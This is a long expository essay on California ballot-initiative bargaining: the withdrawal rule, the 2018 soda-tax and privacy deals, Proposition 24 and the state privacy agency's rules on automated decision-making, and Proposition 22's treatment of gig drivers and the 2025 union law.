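Romero and Puza, of the University of California, Davis, studied the 2016 election, the first under the new rule. They confidentially interviewed people who work on initiatives, and read the public comments and legislative hearing records on that year's measures. Interviewees most often credited the rule with a deal on the minimum wage. A union had gathered enough signatures for a measure that would raise the wage faster than the governor and business groups wanted. The legislature passed a compromise, and the union withdrew its measure.

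Some interviewees thought the rule deserved little credit, because the prospect of a vote would have led the same people to negotiate anyway. The study can't show whether they were right, because it covers only one election and has no earlier one for comparison. It is more useful on where the bargaining happens. SB 1253 moved the legislature's public hearings earlier so that lawmakers and sponsors could reach compromises sooner, but several interviewees called the hearings a formality and said the real negotiations took place in private. The 2016 ballot still had 17 measures, including two on plastic bags and two on the death penalty.

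Sponsors have used the rule more since then. The news site CalMatters, relying on Ballotpedia, counted nine withdrawals of qualified measures before 2024, and never more than three in one election. Then came six in 2024, according to Ballotpedia News. Two of the six were veto referendums, which a 2023 law had added to the rule. By the deadline in June 2026, sponsors had withdrawn another five, and Ballotpedia News put the total since 2014 at 19. (Nine, six and five make 20. Ballotpedia News counted 14 through 2024, where the other figures give 15.)

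Sponsors withdrew six of the 12 measures that qualified in 2024, either as part of a deal or to pursue another strategy. In 2026 they withdrew five of 14. Deals have become an ordinary way to end an initiative for groups that can afford to collect the signatures.

Sponsors got very different things in return for withdrawing their measures. In 2024 the backers of a tax on millionaires to fund pandemic preparedness settled for a broader mandate for an existing medical research program. A nonprofit that wanted personal finance classes in high schools got a law requiring them. Oil companies dropped their referendum on a law that keeps new wells 3,200 feet from homes and schools, and said they would challenge it in court instead. Assemblyman Isaac Bryan, who negotiated that withdrawal, agreed to scale back a separate bill on old wells that he had introduced partly to put pressure on the companies.

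Four of the five withdrawals in 2026 came in pairs. A health workers' union dropped a proposed cap on hospital executives' pay, and the hospitals' association dropped proposed limits on the union's political spending. Uber dropped a measure guaranteeing car-accident victims at least 75 percent of the damages they recover, and the victims' lawyers dropped one requiring ride-hailing companies to report sexual assaults monthly. Each group seems to have written its measure largely to make the other side stop. In both cases the two sides announced an agreement, and none of the four measures went to voters.

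### The soda tax

Critics of the rule usually start with a deal from June 28, 2018. Business groups had qualified a measure, paid for mainly by the beverage industry, that would have required two-thirds of voters to approve any local tax. Local officials had dozens of tax proposals pending and were desperate to keep it off the ballot. The sponsors offered to drop it if the legislature banned new local soda taxes. Legislators passed the ban, which runs until 2031, according to Ballotpedia's *California Two-Thirds Vote for State and Local Revenue Increases Initiative (2018)*.

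Scott Wiener, a Democratic senator from San Francisco, accused the industry during the debate of aiming a nuclear weapon at government. The columnist Dan Walters was milder in CalMatters' *Genteel extortion cancels three ballot measures*. He wrote that the rule lets a group propose something so onerous that its rivals will do whatever is necessary to block it, though he said this wasn't extortion in the criminal sense. He expected business to find the rule especially useful against a liberal legislature.

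In the bargaining model, a sponsor threatens a law and accepts a milder version of it. Here the sponsors threatened local governments' revenue and, in return for withdrawing, got a 12-year ban on new city soda taxes, which applied whatever a city's residents wanted. Voters' views on soda taxes played no part in the deal, so there is no reason to expect that it moved policy toward the median voter.

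Rob Lapsley, president of the California Business Roundtable, which led the campaign, responded that lawmakers should be glad they had the choice, because he firmly believed the initiative would have passed. If he was right, the deal deprived voters of a tax limit that a majority of them wanted. Steinberg, by then mayor of Sacramento, supported a local sales tax that the measure endangered. He said he disliked the industry's move but wasn't offended in principle, "because they used the process".

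Two other sponsors settled on the same day, one over privacy and the other over lead paint. Joel Anderson, a Republican senator, defended the withdrawn initiatives in an Associated Press story that Insurance Journal carried. He said legislators could have acted at any time and "chose not to because it was difficult". Four years earlier, Anderson had voted against SB 1253 on the grounds that it would restrict people's ability to put initiatives before their fellow voters. His defense fits the privacy measure much better than the soda deal, because the legislature had not neglected the subject of the soda sponsors' own measure.

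### The privacy initiative

Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, thought legislators were doing too little about companies collecting and selling personal data, and he blamed the telecommunications industry's power over the legislature. He drafted an initiative with Mary Stone Ross, a lawyer and former CIA analyst. It would have let Californians find out what information a business had about them and forbid the business to sell or disclose it.

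According to Ballotpedia's *California Consumer Personal Information Disclosure and Sale Initiative (2018)*, the two proponents filed their final text in October 2017 and could start collecting signatures on December 18. On May 3, 2018, they reported turning in 625,000 signatures, of which 365,880 had to be valid. The campaign raised $3.05 million, about 98 percent of it from Mactaggart.

The opposing committee, sponsored by the California Chamber of Commerce, raised $2.15 million. Facebook, Google, AT&T, Comcast and Verizon gave $200,000 each, and Amazon and Microsoft gave nearly as much. The committee argued that the measure would cut California off from the global internet and allow costly lawsuits by people who had suffered no harm.

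The companies' position weakened during the signature drive, when news broke that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had kept data on at least 50 million Facebook users. In April, Facebook announced that it would stop funding the committee and said it wanted to support "reasonable privacy measures" instead. A measure against selling personal data was now easy to campaign for. The committee had spent only $1.28 million by the time of the deal, so the expensive part of the campaign was still ahead for both sides.

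On June 21, legislators replaced the contents of AB 375, a bill from the year before on broadband providers' privacy practices, with their alternative. The initiative became eligible for the ballot on June 25. On June 28, the last possible day, the Assembly passed the bill 73 to 0 and the Senate passed it 36 to 0 (LegiScan, *CA AB375*). Governor Jerry Brown signed it that afternoon. CalWatchdog (2018) reported that Mactaggart withdrew the initiative just before the deadline.

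Each side might have feared that the other would take what it wanted and then back out. Mactaggart protected himself by refusing to withdraw the initiative until the governor had signed the bill. According to Plural Policy's summary, the legislature included a clause that kept the law from operating unless the sponsors withdrew the initiative. But the clause couldn't stop later legislators from amending the law.

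The deal was less rushed than the final week suggests. Bob Hertzberg, the senator who led the talks, says negotiating and drafting took months, according to *Will CaCPA's originators regret their deal with the CA legislature*, an account from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. He started from the initiative's text and asked companies what they would change and what would make them walk away. Mactaggart dealt with the legislature and never directly with the companies, marking up each draft to show what he would accept.

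Bollag (2018), in *California lawmakers advance last-minute data privacy bill*, reported that late-night talks on the final Sunday narrowed companies' liability for data breaches. After a coalition funded by technology companies objected, legislators also dropped changes that Mactaggart had suggested. Hannah-Beth Jackson, who chaired the Senate's judiciary committee, voted for the bill but said it had an "enormous" number of problems.

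Ross didn't want to withdraw the initiative. She, Mactaggart and a third founder had agreed at the start to settle if the legislature gave them 90 percent of what they wanted, and on a heated call in late June the other two voted to accept. The California Secretary of State's notice, *Proponents Withdraw Initiative to Establish New Consumer Privacy Rights* (2018), names only Ross and Mactaggart as sponsors. The law requires every sponsor's signature to withdraw a measure, so Ross could apparently have kept it on the ballot by refusing to sign. But the campaign's bylaws required her to sign if she lost the vote, and she signed.

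### What the deal changed

The law kept the main rights in the initiative and changed much of what stood behind them.

| | Initiative | Law of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers' right to sue | For any violation | Only for certain data breaches |
| Charging more to people who refuse the sale of their data | Forbidden | Allowed, within limits |
| Right to have data deleted | No | Yes |
| Size at which a business is covered by revenue alone | $50 million a year | More than $25 million a year |
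| Vote needed for legislators to amend it | 70 percent of each house | Simple majority |

Consumers gained some protections from the legislature's version, which covered smaller companies, added the right to deletion, and barred the sale of data about anyone under 16 without consent. Their greatest loss was the right to sue. Under the initiative, a consumer could have claimed $1,000 for each violation, so a company that mishandled the data of a million Californians could in theory have owed $1 billion. The law left most enforcement to the attorney general, gave companies 30 days to fix a violation before any fine, and capped fines at $7,500 for each intentional violation.

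Mactaggart recalled that many people in the industry told him some version of "we hate your private right of action" but objected much less to most of the rest of his proposal. He accepted the cut to that right because the attorney general could still enforce the law without proving that anyone had suffered damage, which he considered a huge change from earlier privacy laws.

Ross also objected to the law's definition of a sale. The initiative's definition had included sharing data for another company's commercial purposes, and she said that most of the companies shared data rather than selling it. The law's definition was broader than she implied, because it covered data exchanged for "other valuable consideration" as well as for money. Still, it left companies room to argue that passing data to an advertising partner was not a sale.

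This list shows why opponents preferred the law. Sarah Boot, the Chamber of Commerce's lobbyist, told senators that the bill was "deeply flawed" but that the initiative was "even worse". Under the initiative, 25 of the Assembly's 80 members could have blocked any later change that companies wanted, based on the threshold reported in Government Technology's *Major California Privacy Legislation and Ballot Measure Race Toward Looming Deadline*. Changing the law required only a simple majority, and companies had until it took effect in 2020 to win one.

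Chris Hoofnagle, a Berkeley law professor who had advised the campaign, thought the gaps in the law helped explain the unanimous vote. Leaders had promised amendments, so members could vote yes while saying the law needed fixing.

The deal gave Californians privacy rights without a campaign or the risk of losing the vote. By Mactaggart's account, the legislature would never have passed those rights on its own. In return, Californians gave up most of their power to enforce the rights themselves, and legislators who had acted only under pressure could later amend them. Ross called that pressure a hammer and said soon afterward that "now that hammer isn't there".

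Her worry applies to any such deal, but the simple bargaining model omits this problem because it treats the law as final. More than 30 industry groups asked for "immediate" changes within six weeks of the vote. Legislators passed a first set of mostly technical amendments, which Brown signed in September 2018. In 2019 they exempted most data about employees and job applicants for a year. These changes did not gut the law, but a bill that year to let consumers sue over any violation, as the initiative had promised, died in committee.

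### Proposition 24

In 2019 Mactaggart filed a new initiative to strengthen the law and create an agency to enforce it, as Ballotpedia News' *Californians could vote on ballot initiative expanding consumer information law* reported. This time he kept the measure on the ballot, and voters approved it as Proposition 24 in November 2020 with 56 percent of the vote.

The measure restored some of the protections lost in 2018. It let people refuse the "sharing" of their data for targeted advertising, which closed the gap Ross had complained about, and it ended companies' guaranteed 30 days to fix violations. But it still left out the general right to sue. Ross and the American Civil Liberties Union's California affiliates opposed the measure, partly because companies could still charge people more for refusing the sale of their data.

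Mactaggart's 2018 initiative had set a high threshold for amendments, which would have hindered useful corrections as well as attempts to weaken the law. He learned from this when he wrote his second initiative. *A Letter from Alastair Mactaggart* explains that legislators would need only a simple majority to amend the law, but every amendment would have to further its purposes. Legislators could therefore strengthen the law easily, while anyone who thought an amendment weakened it could go to court. This gave Californians their strongest protection yet against the legislature reversing their privacy rights.

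Proposition 24 also set up the California Privacy Protection Agency. The governor, the attorney general and the leaders of the legislature appoint its five board members. The agency had to write many rules, including rules on automated decision-making technology, meaning software that makes or largely replaces a human decision about a person. These rules were to give people the right to opt out of such technology and to get "meaningful information about the logic involved".

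The measure didn't define automated decision-making technology or say which decisions the rules should cover. The official summary that voters received didn't mention automated decisions at all, only that the measure required "substantive regulations". Voters had approved an agency and a general instruction, leaving five appointees to make most of the choices about how far the public could control these systems. This made the rules more expert and easier to revise, but also opened them to ordinary lobbying.

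### From a wide draft to narrow rules

The agency had a July 2022 deadline for its rules, but it did not publish its first draft on automated decisions until November 2023. The draft was broad, counting software as automated decision-making technology even if it only helped a person decide. It covered important decisions in areas such as jobs, lending, housing and health care, as well as monitoring employees and students and profiling people in public places, for example by facial recognition. Profiling means using software to assess or predict things about a person, such as their interests or performance at work.

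The draft also included options for the board to cover profiling for targeted advertising, the profiling of children, and the use of personal data to train the technology. In most of these cases a business would have had to tell people beforehand, explain the system on request, and let them opt out.

The board voted four to one in November 2024 to begin the formal process with a version that kept most of this, including the advertising and training provisions. Mactaggart, who had joined the board the year before, voted no. He argued that the draft reached far beyond privacy and would cover ordinary business software.

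Most of the pressure to narrow the rules came from business. The Chamber of Commerce and technology trade groups objected to their cost and said voters had asked for privacy rules, not general regulation of artificial intelligence. A group of legislators made a similar argument in early 2025, and Governor Newsom wrote to the board in April, warning it against overreaching. Labor unions and digital rights groups urged the board to keep the broad version because workers have little power to refuse an employer's software.

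In May 2025 the board gave the critics most of what they wanted. It dropped the draft's opt-outs from profiling for targeted advertising, from profiling in public places and at work or school, and from the use of personal data for training. It also removed the draft's references to artificial intelligence. Agency staff estimated that the changes would cut businesses' first-year costs for these provisions from $834 million to $143 million, and that about 90% of the businesses the earlier version covered would no longer have to comply.

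The board adopted the final rules that July, and the state office that reviews regulations approved them in September. They took effect on January 1, 2026, but businesses that already use the technology have until January 1, 2027, to meet the requirements on automated decisions.

The rules apply when a business uses the technology for a "significant decision", meaning one about financial or lending services, housing, education, employment or health care. The earlier version also covered insurance, criminal justice and essential goods such as groceries. The business must give notice before it uses the technology. Anyone affected can ask how the system reached its result in their case, and can usually opt out.

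An employer doesn't have to offer the opt-out for hiring if it uses the software only to judge how well applicants would do the job, and the software works for that purpose without unlawfully discriminating. A business can also avoid offering it by letting people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision.

The new definition of the technology probably matters more than any of the exceptions. Software now counts only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. If a landlord's program rejects every apartment applicant below a certain score and nobody looks at the rejections, the rules apply. They don't apply if an employee who understands the scores reviews them along with the rest of each application and has the authority to decide otherwise. The 2023 draft would have covered both cases.

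The rule therefore gives the landlord a reason to put a competent person in charge, which may help applicants a good deal. But it also gives the landlord a reason to claim to have one already, and rejected applicants will find that hard to check. Someone who signs off on hundreds of scores a day without examining them doesn't meet the standard, but only an investigation is likely to reveal this.

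The rules still cover some monitoring of workers and students. A business that uses software to draw conclusions about them from systematic observation must assess the risks to their privacy and report to the agency, but these rules give them no right to opt out.

The narrowing gave the public less control than the earlier drafts had offered. Whether it went against what voters wanted is harder to say, because nobody had asked them how much a machine must contribute for a decision to count as automated. The law's sponsor had wanted narrower rules himself, so the change was not simply a victory for companies over him. The amendment clause did not help supporters of the broad version, because it restrains the legislature and this time the agency did the narrowing. But the instruction in Proposition 24 still stands, so a later board could widen the rules again without a new law or another vote.

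## Proposition 22: how gig companies wrote their own labor law

Californians approved Proposition 22 in November 2020, in the same election in which they strengthened their privacy law. Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart and Postmates had put Proposition 22 on the ballot to escape a labor law that legislators had passed the year before.

Software manages most of the work on these companies' apps. It matches each ride or delivery request with a driver, sets the pay and collects customers' ratings, and drivers with poor ratings can lose access. *Gig Passenger and Delivery Driver Pay in Five Metro Areas* (Jacobs, Reich and colleagues, 2024), a University of California, Berkeley study, points out that the companies know a lot about what pay each driver will accept and can adjust their offers to match. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, described the strategy to investors as "offering the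 right trip, at the right price to the right driver".

An employer must pay at least the minimum wage for every hour worked, whatever its software offers for a single trip. It must also pay overtime, provide sick leave, and cover unemployment insurance and workers' compensation, which pays for injuries on the job. Independent contractors get none of this, so drivers' legal status largely determined how freely the companies could set pay by algorithm.

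### The law the companies wanted to escape

In 2018 the California Supreme Court adopted a strict test of who is a contractor, which it describes in *Castellanos v. State of California* (2024). A company has to show that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and independently runs a business doing that kind of work. The second condition is especially hard for Uber to meet, because carrying passengers is its usual business.

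Legislators wrote the test into law in 2019 with Assembly Bill 5 (AB 5), written by Lorena Gonzalez, a San Diego Democrat. The bill exempted some occupations, including doctors and real estate agents, but not app drivers.

In the summer of 2019, Uber and Lyft proposed a compromise in which drivers would remain contractors but receive a minimum rate for time spent on trips, some benefits and an association to represent them. In August the two companies and DoorDash pledged $90 million for an initiative if the talks failed. Legislators passed AB 5 in September anyway, and the companies filed their measure on October 29.

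The bargaining model suggests that this threat should have worked. The companies could easily pay for a campaign, and they wanted looser rules than legislators did. Voters turned out to be closer to the companies' position. Legislators may have misjudged voters, or preferred losing at the ballot box to abandoning the unions that backed AB 5. Once the companies were writing the law alone, they dropped their offer of an association, and their initiative made it very hard for legislators to give drivers one.

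AB 5 took effect in January 2020, but the companies kept treating drivers as contractors, and the state sued Uber and Lyft. In August a judge ordered them to reclassify their drivers. Both companies prepared to suspend service in California, but an appeals court put the order on hold. In October, less than two weeks before the election, the appeals court upheld the order.

### What the measure contained

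*Protect App-Based Drivers and Services Act* (2021), the Protect App-Based Drivers & Services campaign's annotated copy of the text, shows how thoroughly the companies replaced ordinary labor law with their own.

Drivers are contractors as long as the company doesn't set their hours, make them accept a particular request, or stop them from working for a rival when they aren't on a job.

In return, drivers get a guaranteed minimum of 120 percent of the local minimum wage, but only for "engaged time", which runs from accepting a request to completing it. They also get 30 cents, adjusted for inflation, for each mile they drive during engaged time. Tips are extra. The company adds up a driver's earnings over a period of up to two weeks and makes up any shortfall. The guarantee doesn't set a minimum for each trip, so the company can still use its software to price individual trips as it likes.

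The health stipend also depends on engaged time. Drivers who average at least 25 engaged hours a week for one company over a quarter get 82 percent of the average premium for a basic plan on the state's insurance exchange. Those who average 15 to 25 hours get half as much. The companies must also provide accident insurance that covers at least $1 million in medical costs and replaces part of an injured driver's income for up to two years. Drivers can appeal if a company ends their contract, but the company runs the process.

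Cities and counties can no longer make their own rules on drivers' pay, scheduling, benefits, licensing, insurance or termination. A higher local minimum wage still raises drivers' guaranteed pay, and local rules from before October 29, 2019 can stand. But no California city can now set a pay standard like New York City's from 2019, which covers ride-hailing drivers' expenses and sick leave.

Legislators can amend Proposition 22 only with a seven-eighths vote in each house (70 of the 80 Assembly members and 35 of the 40 senators). The amendment must also further the law's purposes, and its final text must be public for at least 12 business days before either house passes it. Under another clause, no change to contractor status counts as furthering those purposes. Legislators therefore can't change drivers' status without voter approval, even by a unanimous vote.

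Two other provisions kept legislators from getting around this rule. Any law allowing an organization to represent drivers counted as an amendment and needed a seven-eighths vote. The same threshold applied to any conflicting law passed between the filing date and the day the measure took effect, so legislators couldn't undercut the measure during the campaign.

### What the guarantee is worth over ten hours

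The guarantee of 120 percent of the minimum wage does not cover the time drivers spend waiting. Jacobs and colleagues found that California passenger drivers spend about 30 percent of their working time waiting for a request or driving back from a drop-off. Suppose a driver is logged in for ten hours, seven of them engaged, in a place where the minimum wage is $15. The driver covers 200 miles, 140 of them engaged, and running the car costs 58.5 cents a mile, the federal rate for business driving in early 2022.

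| | Employee on the minimum wage | Contractor on the Proposition 22 minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for time | 10 hours at $15 = $150 | 7 hours at $18 = $126 |
| Payment for miles | 200 at 58.5 cents = $117 | 140 at 30 cents = $42 |
| Cost of the car | $117 | $117 |
| What the driver keeps | $150 | $51 |
| Per hour logged in | $15.00 | $5.10 |

Unpaid waiting time alone reduces the guarantee from $18 an hour to $12.60, which is 16 percent below the minimum wage. Even before car costs, the guarantee would exceed the minimum wage only if a driver spent less than a sixth of the time waiting.

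The rest of the difference depends on the cost per mile. The companies argue that reimbursement should cover fuel and maintenance, but not all the value a car loses through use. If the car costs only 30 cents a mile, the driver keeps $108, or $10.80 an hour, still well short of $15.

The guarantee matters much more to food delivery drivers than to passenger drivers, most of whom earn more than this minimum. In the data that Jacobs and colleagues used, only 5 percent of Uber's passenger drivers received a payment to bring them up to the guarantee, compared with 48 percent of Uber Eats drivers and 66 percent of DoorDash drivers.

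### The campaign and the vote

*California's Lyft and Uber drivers union is official* (Leathley, 2026) reports that the companies spent more than $200 million to promote the measure. No earlier campaign for a California ballot measure had spent as much. Opponents, mostly unions, spent around $20 million. At one point, according to the news site IVN, Uber, Lyft and DoorDash had put in about $48 million each, Instacart $28 million and Postmates $10 million, while the opposing committee had $4.8 million.

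The companies could also reach people through their apps. Uber sent messages about the measure to riders and drivers, and some drivers sued, arguing that Uber was pressuring them to support the campaign. Instacart asked some of its workers to put stickers backing the measure in customers' orders.

State officials, not the campaign, wrote the official description of the measure. The attorney general's title said that it "exempts" companies "from providing employee benefits to certain drivers", and the companies sued unsuccessfully to change that wording. The state's voter guide included *Proposition 22* (2020), an analysis by the nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office. It explained that the earnings guarantee didn't cover waiting time and that cities would lose some of their power to regulate, but it did not mention the seven-eighths rule.

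Proposition 22 passed with 58.6 percent of the vote. A September poll by Berkeley's Institute of Governmental Studies had found 39 percent of likely voters in favor, 36 percent opposed, and a quarter undecided. By late October, 46 percent were in favor and 42 percent opposed. Undecided voters usually move toward no, but the final yes vote was slightly higher than October's supporters and undecided voters combined, who made up 58 percent.

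One likely reason is that a yes vote felt like the status quo. The companies had never reclassified their drivers, so voters who liked the service could keep it by voting yes. A no vote might have led to higher fares, longer waits or a shutdown. In the model that Gerber adapted, a bad alternative strengthens the sponsor's position, and the companies had helped make a no vote look bad.

Some voters also seem to have misunderstood the choice. In a survey of early voters reported by the Washington Post, about 40 percent of those who voted yes said they wanted drivers to be able to earn a living wage. Their belief had some basis, because the measure requires benefits that contractors aren't otherwise guaranteed, as Urban and Zaechelein (2020) noted in an analysis for the University of the Pacific's law school. But drivers would have had a stronger guarantee as employees. The survey can't show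 how these people would have voted had they known that, so it doesn't prove that confusion decided the result.

### The courts and Castellanos

Drivers and the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) challenged the measure in early 2021, with Hector Castellanos, who drove for Uber and Lyft, as lead plaintiff. The plaintiffs relied on a clause in the state constitution that gives the legislature "plenary power, unlimited by any provision of this Constitution" to create a workers' compensation system. Proposition 22 took drivers out of that system and kept legislators from putting them back. The plaintiffs argued that an ordinary statute couldn't do this, even one that voters had approved.

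In August 2021 Judge Frank Roesch of Alameda County agreed. He ruled that voters could limit an "unlimited" power only by amending the constitution. He also struck down the whole measure, because the companies had written it to fall entirely if a court voided any part of the section on contractor status. That clause also meant that drivers would have lost the guaranteed pay and the health stipend if they had won employee status in court. The measure stayed in force while the companies and the state appealed.

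A divided appeals court reversed most of the ruling in March 2023, holding that voters and legislators share the power to make laws on workers' compensation. But it gave the unions their only lasting win in the case by striking down two of the clauses that defined what counted as an amendment, including the one on laws that let an organization represent drivers. Ballotpedia's *California App Based Drivers Regulations Initiative (2020)* describes the result as removing the seven-eighths requirement for changes to workers' collective bargaining rights.

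On July 25, 2024, the state supreme court unanimously upheld the section on contractor status. Justice Goodwin Liu relied on a 2006 decision about nearly identical wording elsewhere in the constitution. The court had found then that voters who created the initiative process in 1911 were very unlikely to have meant to limit it, without saying so, through another provision they approved at the same election.

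The court declined to decide whether the amendment clause unlawfully stops legislators from restoring drivers' workers' compensation. *Supreme Court rejects a challenge to Prop. 22, defers judgment on another* (2024), a post on the appellate lawyers' blog At the Lectern, observed that it was now up to the legislature to act. Legislators could pass a law restoring the coverage by an ordinary majority and defend it in court.

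The ruling makes a statute look attractive to sponsors of future initiatives. The companies needed fewer signatures than for a constitutional amendment, and still got a rule on contractor status that legislators can't change without voter approval.

### What drivers earn

Estimates of drivers' hourly pay under Proposition 22 range from about $6 to more than $37. Most of the difference comes from what researchers count as working time and how much they subtract for car expenses.

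Jacobs and colleagues, funded by the Ford Foundation, used records from Gridwise, an app drivers use to track their trips and earnings. Their data covered 52,370 trips by 1,088 drivers in five metropolitan areas over two weeks in January 2022. They excluded anyone who worked less than ten hours in that time and calculated median hourly pay for California's passenger drivers in several ways.

| Median hourly pay, California passenger drivers | Without tips | With tips |
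|---|---|---|
| Before expenses, engaged time only | $32.22 | $35.62 |
| Before expenses, all working time | $21.61 | $24.07 |
| After expenses, all working time | $7.12 | $9.09 |
| After expenses, adjusted for the taxes and benefits an employer would cover | $5.97 | $7.63 |

The companies' coalition paid for a competing study by Berkeley Research Group, a consulting firm with no connection to the university's study. *Economic Impact of App-Based Rideshare and Delivery Network Platforms in California, 2023* (Lewin, Hamm and Kim, 2025) used the companies' own data and found that drivers earned an average of $37.40 an hour with tips, counting only engaged time and before expenses. An earlier study from the UC Riverside Center for Economic Forecasting and Development (2022), which the coalition also published, found hourly earnings of more than $30 on the same basis in every metropolitan region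 of the state.

These figures are close to the first row of the table, so the two sides largely agree about what the apps pay. Jacobs and colleagues estimated pay for passenger and delivery drivers combined at about 10 percent more than the figure they derived from Uber's published data.

The two groups disagree about whether to count waiting time. Lewin and colleagues point out that a logged-in driver may be at home or working on another app. Jacobs and colleagues respond that having drivers available at short notice makes prompt service possible, and that an employer would have to pay for this time. They also combined a driver's earnings from every app used in a shift, so a job on a second app counts toward pay.

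The cost of the car matters even more. Two studies of Seattle drivers in 2020 found almost the same pay before expenses, $23.20 and $23.32 an hour, when they measured working time the same way. But the first, which used Uber and Lyft data, assumed that driving cost 19 cents a mile, while the second used a federal rate of 55 cents. Their published estimates of pay after expenses were $23.25 and $11.43 an hour. The first study's main estimate also excluded some waiting time. Lewin and colleagues suggest in a footnote that expenses might take 10 percent of earnings, while in the Berkeley data expenses take about two-thirds of what passenger drivers make before tips.

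The federal rate includes the costs of owning a car, so it probably overstates expenses for someone who drives a few hours a week in a car they would have anyway. It is much more accurate for someone who drives full time and wears out a car in a few years. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which worked for neither side, estimated before the vote that most drivers made $11 to $16 an hour after waiting time and expenses. California's minimum wage for large employers was $13 at the time.

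None of these studies isolates the effect of the measure. Protect App-Based Drivers & Services stressed that hourly earnings in the Riverside study had risen 26 percent since 2019, but in 2021 the companies were also paying bonuses to bring drivers back after the pandemic. Jacobs and colleagues found that California's passenger drivers earned less after expenses than those in Boston, Chicago and Seattle, who took home a median of $10.64 an hour before tips. Differences between the cities could explain some of this gap. Delivery drivers in California earned $5.93 an hour after expenses and before tips, compared with 48 cents elsewhere. The guarantee plausibly explains their higher earnings, since so many of them received the extra payments.

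Several surveys found that about 10 percent of drivers had received the health stipend, according to Jacobs and colleagues. At the waiting times they measured, a driver would have to be logged in with one company for about 36 hours a week to reach 25 engaged hours. CalMatters reported in 2024 that no state agency was enforcing the earnings guarantee.

### Flexibility and who speaks for drivers

The companies' main argument was that drivers valued choosing when to work and would lose that choice as employees, not that contractors earn more per hour. The Legislative Analyst's Office told voters much the same thing. No law requires employers to set shifts, but a company that pays for waiting time has a reason to limit how many drivers are logged in at once. Some drivers would then earn more, and others couldn't work when they wanted.

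Supporters also say that drivers wanted the measure. The employers' law firm Proskauer wrote in its *Castellanos v. State of Cal., 16 Cal. 5th 588 (2024)* (2024) that 87 percent of drivers had supported it, but gave no source for the figure. Opponents included organized drivers, some of whom had spent years campaigning for employee status.

Both sides can plausibly claim to speak for drivers, because most drivers work few hours, while those who work long hours provide a large share of trips. Lewin and colleagues report that 69 percent of drivers worked less than five hours a week on any one app. That figure overstates how casual the work is, since it leaves out waiting time and averages in weeks when a driver did nothing, but most people who sign up clearly drive only a little. Jacobs and colleagues found that drivers who worked at least 32 hours a week provided 49 percent of passenger trips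 in their sample. A survey that counts every driver equally therefore mostly reflects the views of people for whom this is a side job. They have good reason to prefer flexibility, while those who depend on the apps for a living have more to gain from a minimum wage and workers' compensation.

*Rigging the Gig* (2020), from the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group, argues that Proposition 22 let an industry buy its way out of a law that applied to everyone else. California's courts, legislature and executive had all treated gig drivers as employees, and the companies went to the ballot only after failing to get an exemption. But the 58.6 percent who voted yes included many people with no stake in the companies, and the legislature had passed AB 5 without a popular vote.

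### The 2025 union law

The 2023 appeals ruling allowed the legislature to give drivers the right to unionize by a simple majority vote. In 2025 Assembly Democrats Buffy Wicks and Marc Berman introduced AB 1340, sponsored by SEIU, to do this. Uber and Lyft at first opposed it while sponsoring their own bill, SB 371, to cut the insurance they had to carry for accidents caused by uninsured or underinsured drivers.

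In August the two sides made a deal. *Governor Newsom, Pro Tem McGuire, Speaker Rivas announce support for legislation* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025) presented the bills as a single agreement. The companies dropped their opposition to the union, and in return their required insurance coverage fell from $1 million to $60,000 per person and $300,000 per accident. Lyft said this would keep fares affordable, which may well be true, but passengers and drivers with serious injuries now have less insurance to claim on.

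The Senate passed AB 1340 by 28 to 10, according to Contra Costa News' *Bill To Allow Rideshare Drivers to Unionize in California* (2025), and the Assembly gave its final approval by 60 to 15, according to LegiScan's *CA AB1340* (2025). The companies' original seven-eighths rule would have required 35 and 70 votes. If it had survived in court, drivers would have needed much more support from legislators, or another initiative.

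The measure still limits what the union can do. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1340* (2025), drivers remain contractors, and an agreement can't reduce the Proposition 22 guarantees. The union and the companies must bargain in good faith over pay. If they can't agree, an arbitrator can impose terms on subjects such as paid leave, appeals by drivers who lose access to the app, and what drivers are told about each trip. On pay above the guarantee, the arbitrator can only make recommendations, which the companies may reject. The law cites Proposition 22 as the reason, because it limits the terms the state can impose. Any agreement also needs the approval of the two largest companies, Uber and Lyft, so either can block it.

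The law also gives each company "exclusive control" over its pricing and its algorithm. The union can bargain over how much drivers earn and what the app must tell them, but it can't demand a say in how the software sets the pay for a trip or chooses who gets it. This is a significant concession because the software's offers determine most of what a driver earns. Rideshare Drivers United, a separate drivers' group, complained of "secretive algorithms, constantly changing pay systems" in *Recognition Under AB 1340 Is One Step* (2026). It had called the 2025 agreement a giveaway because it guaranteed savings for the companies but no raise for drivers.

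A union can win recognition with the support of 30 percent of active drivers, meaning those who have completed at least the median number of rides in the past six months. If it lacks a majority, a rival union or opponents with 30 percent support have 30 days to force an election. The California Gig Workers Union reached the threshold in August 2026, as KQED's *Uber, Lyft Drivers Prepared to Form Union* reported, and the state certified it on September 9. Castellanos, who had lost his case two years earlier, called it "so incredible". The union planned to survey drivers before negotiating a first contract. If the talks stall, neither side can force mediation until 210 days after the first request to bargain, so April 2027 at the earliest.

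### The same strategy in other states

The companies also gathered signatures for a 2022 Massachusetts measure similar to Proposition 22, but the state's highest court struck it from the ballot that June. Massachusetts requires the parts of an initiative to be related, and the court found that the measure combined drivers' status with an obscurely worded limit on the companies' liability to people injured in accidents. California also limits an initiative to one subject, but its courts have applied the rule loosely.

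The companies prepared another measure for 2024. By then the state's attorney general was suing Uber and Lyft for misclassifying drivers, and the trial began in May. The companies risked a damaging verdict and the state a damaging vote, and they settled in June. Uber and Lyft paid $175 million and dropped their ballot campaign. Drivers remained contractors but received a minimum of $32.50 per engaged hour, paid sick leave and a health stipend.

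That minimum is much higher than California's. In 2024 Proposition 22 guaranteed $19.20 per engaged hour where the state minimum wage applied, plus 35 cents a mile, or $26.20 an hour for a driver covering 20 engaged miles in that time. Massachusetts drivers got better terms without a vote on their pay, probably because the companies had already lost one ballot measure in court and were on trial.

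In November 2024, Massachusetts voters approved Question 3, a union-backed initiative that gave ride-hailing drivers the right to unionize as contractors. *Two Paths for Rideshare Organizing* (Fong, 2026) reports that drivers there certified a union in May 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Uber, Lyft Drop Opposition to California Driver Union Bill* (2025) compared California's union bill with a ballot measure of this kind. Illinois passed a similar law in August 2026.

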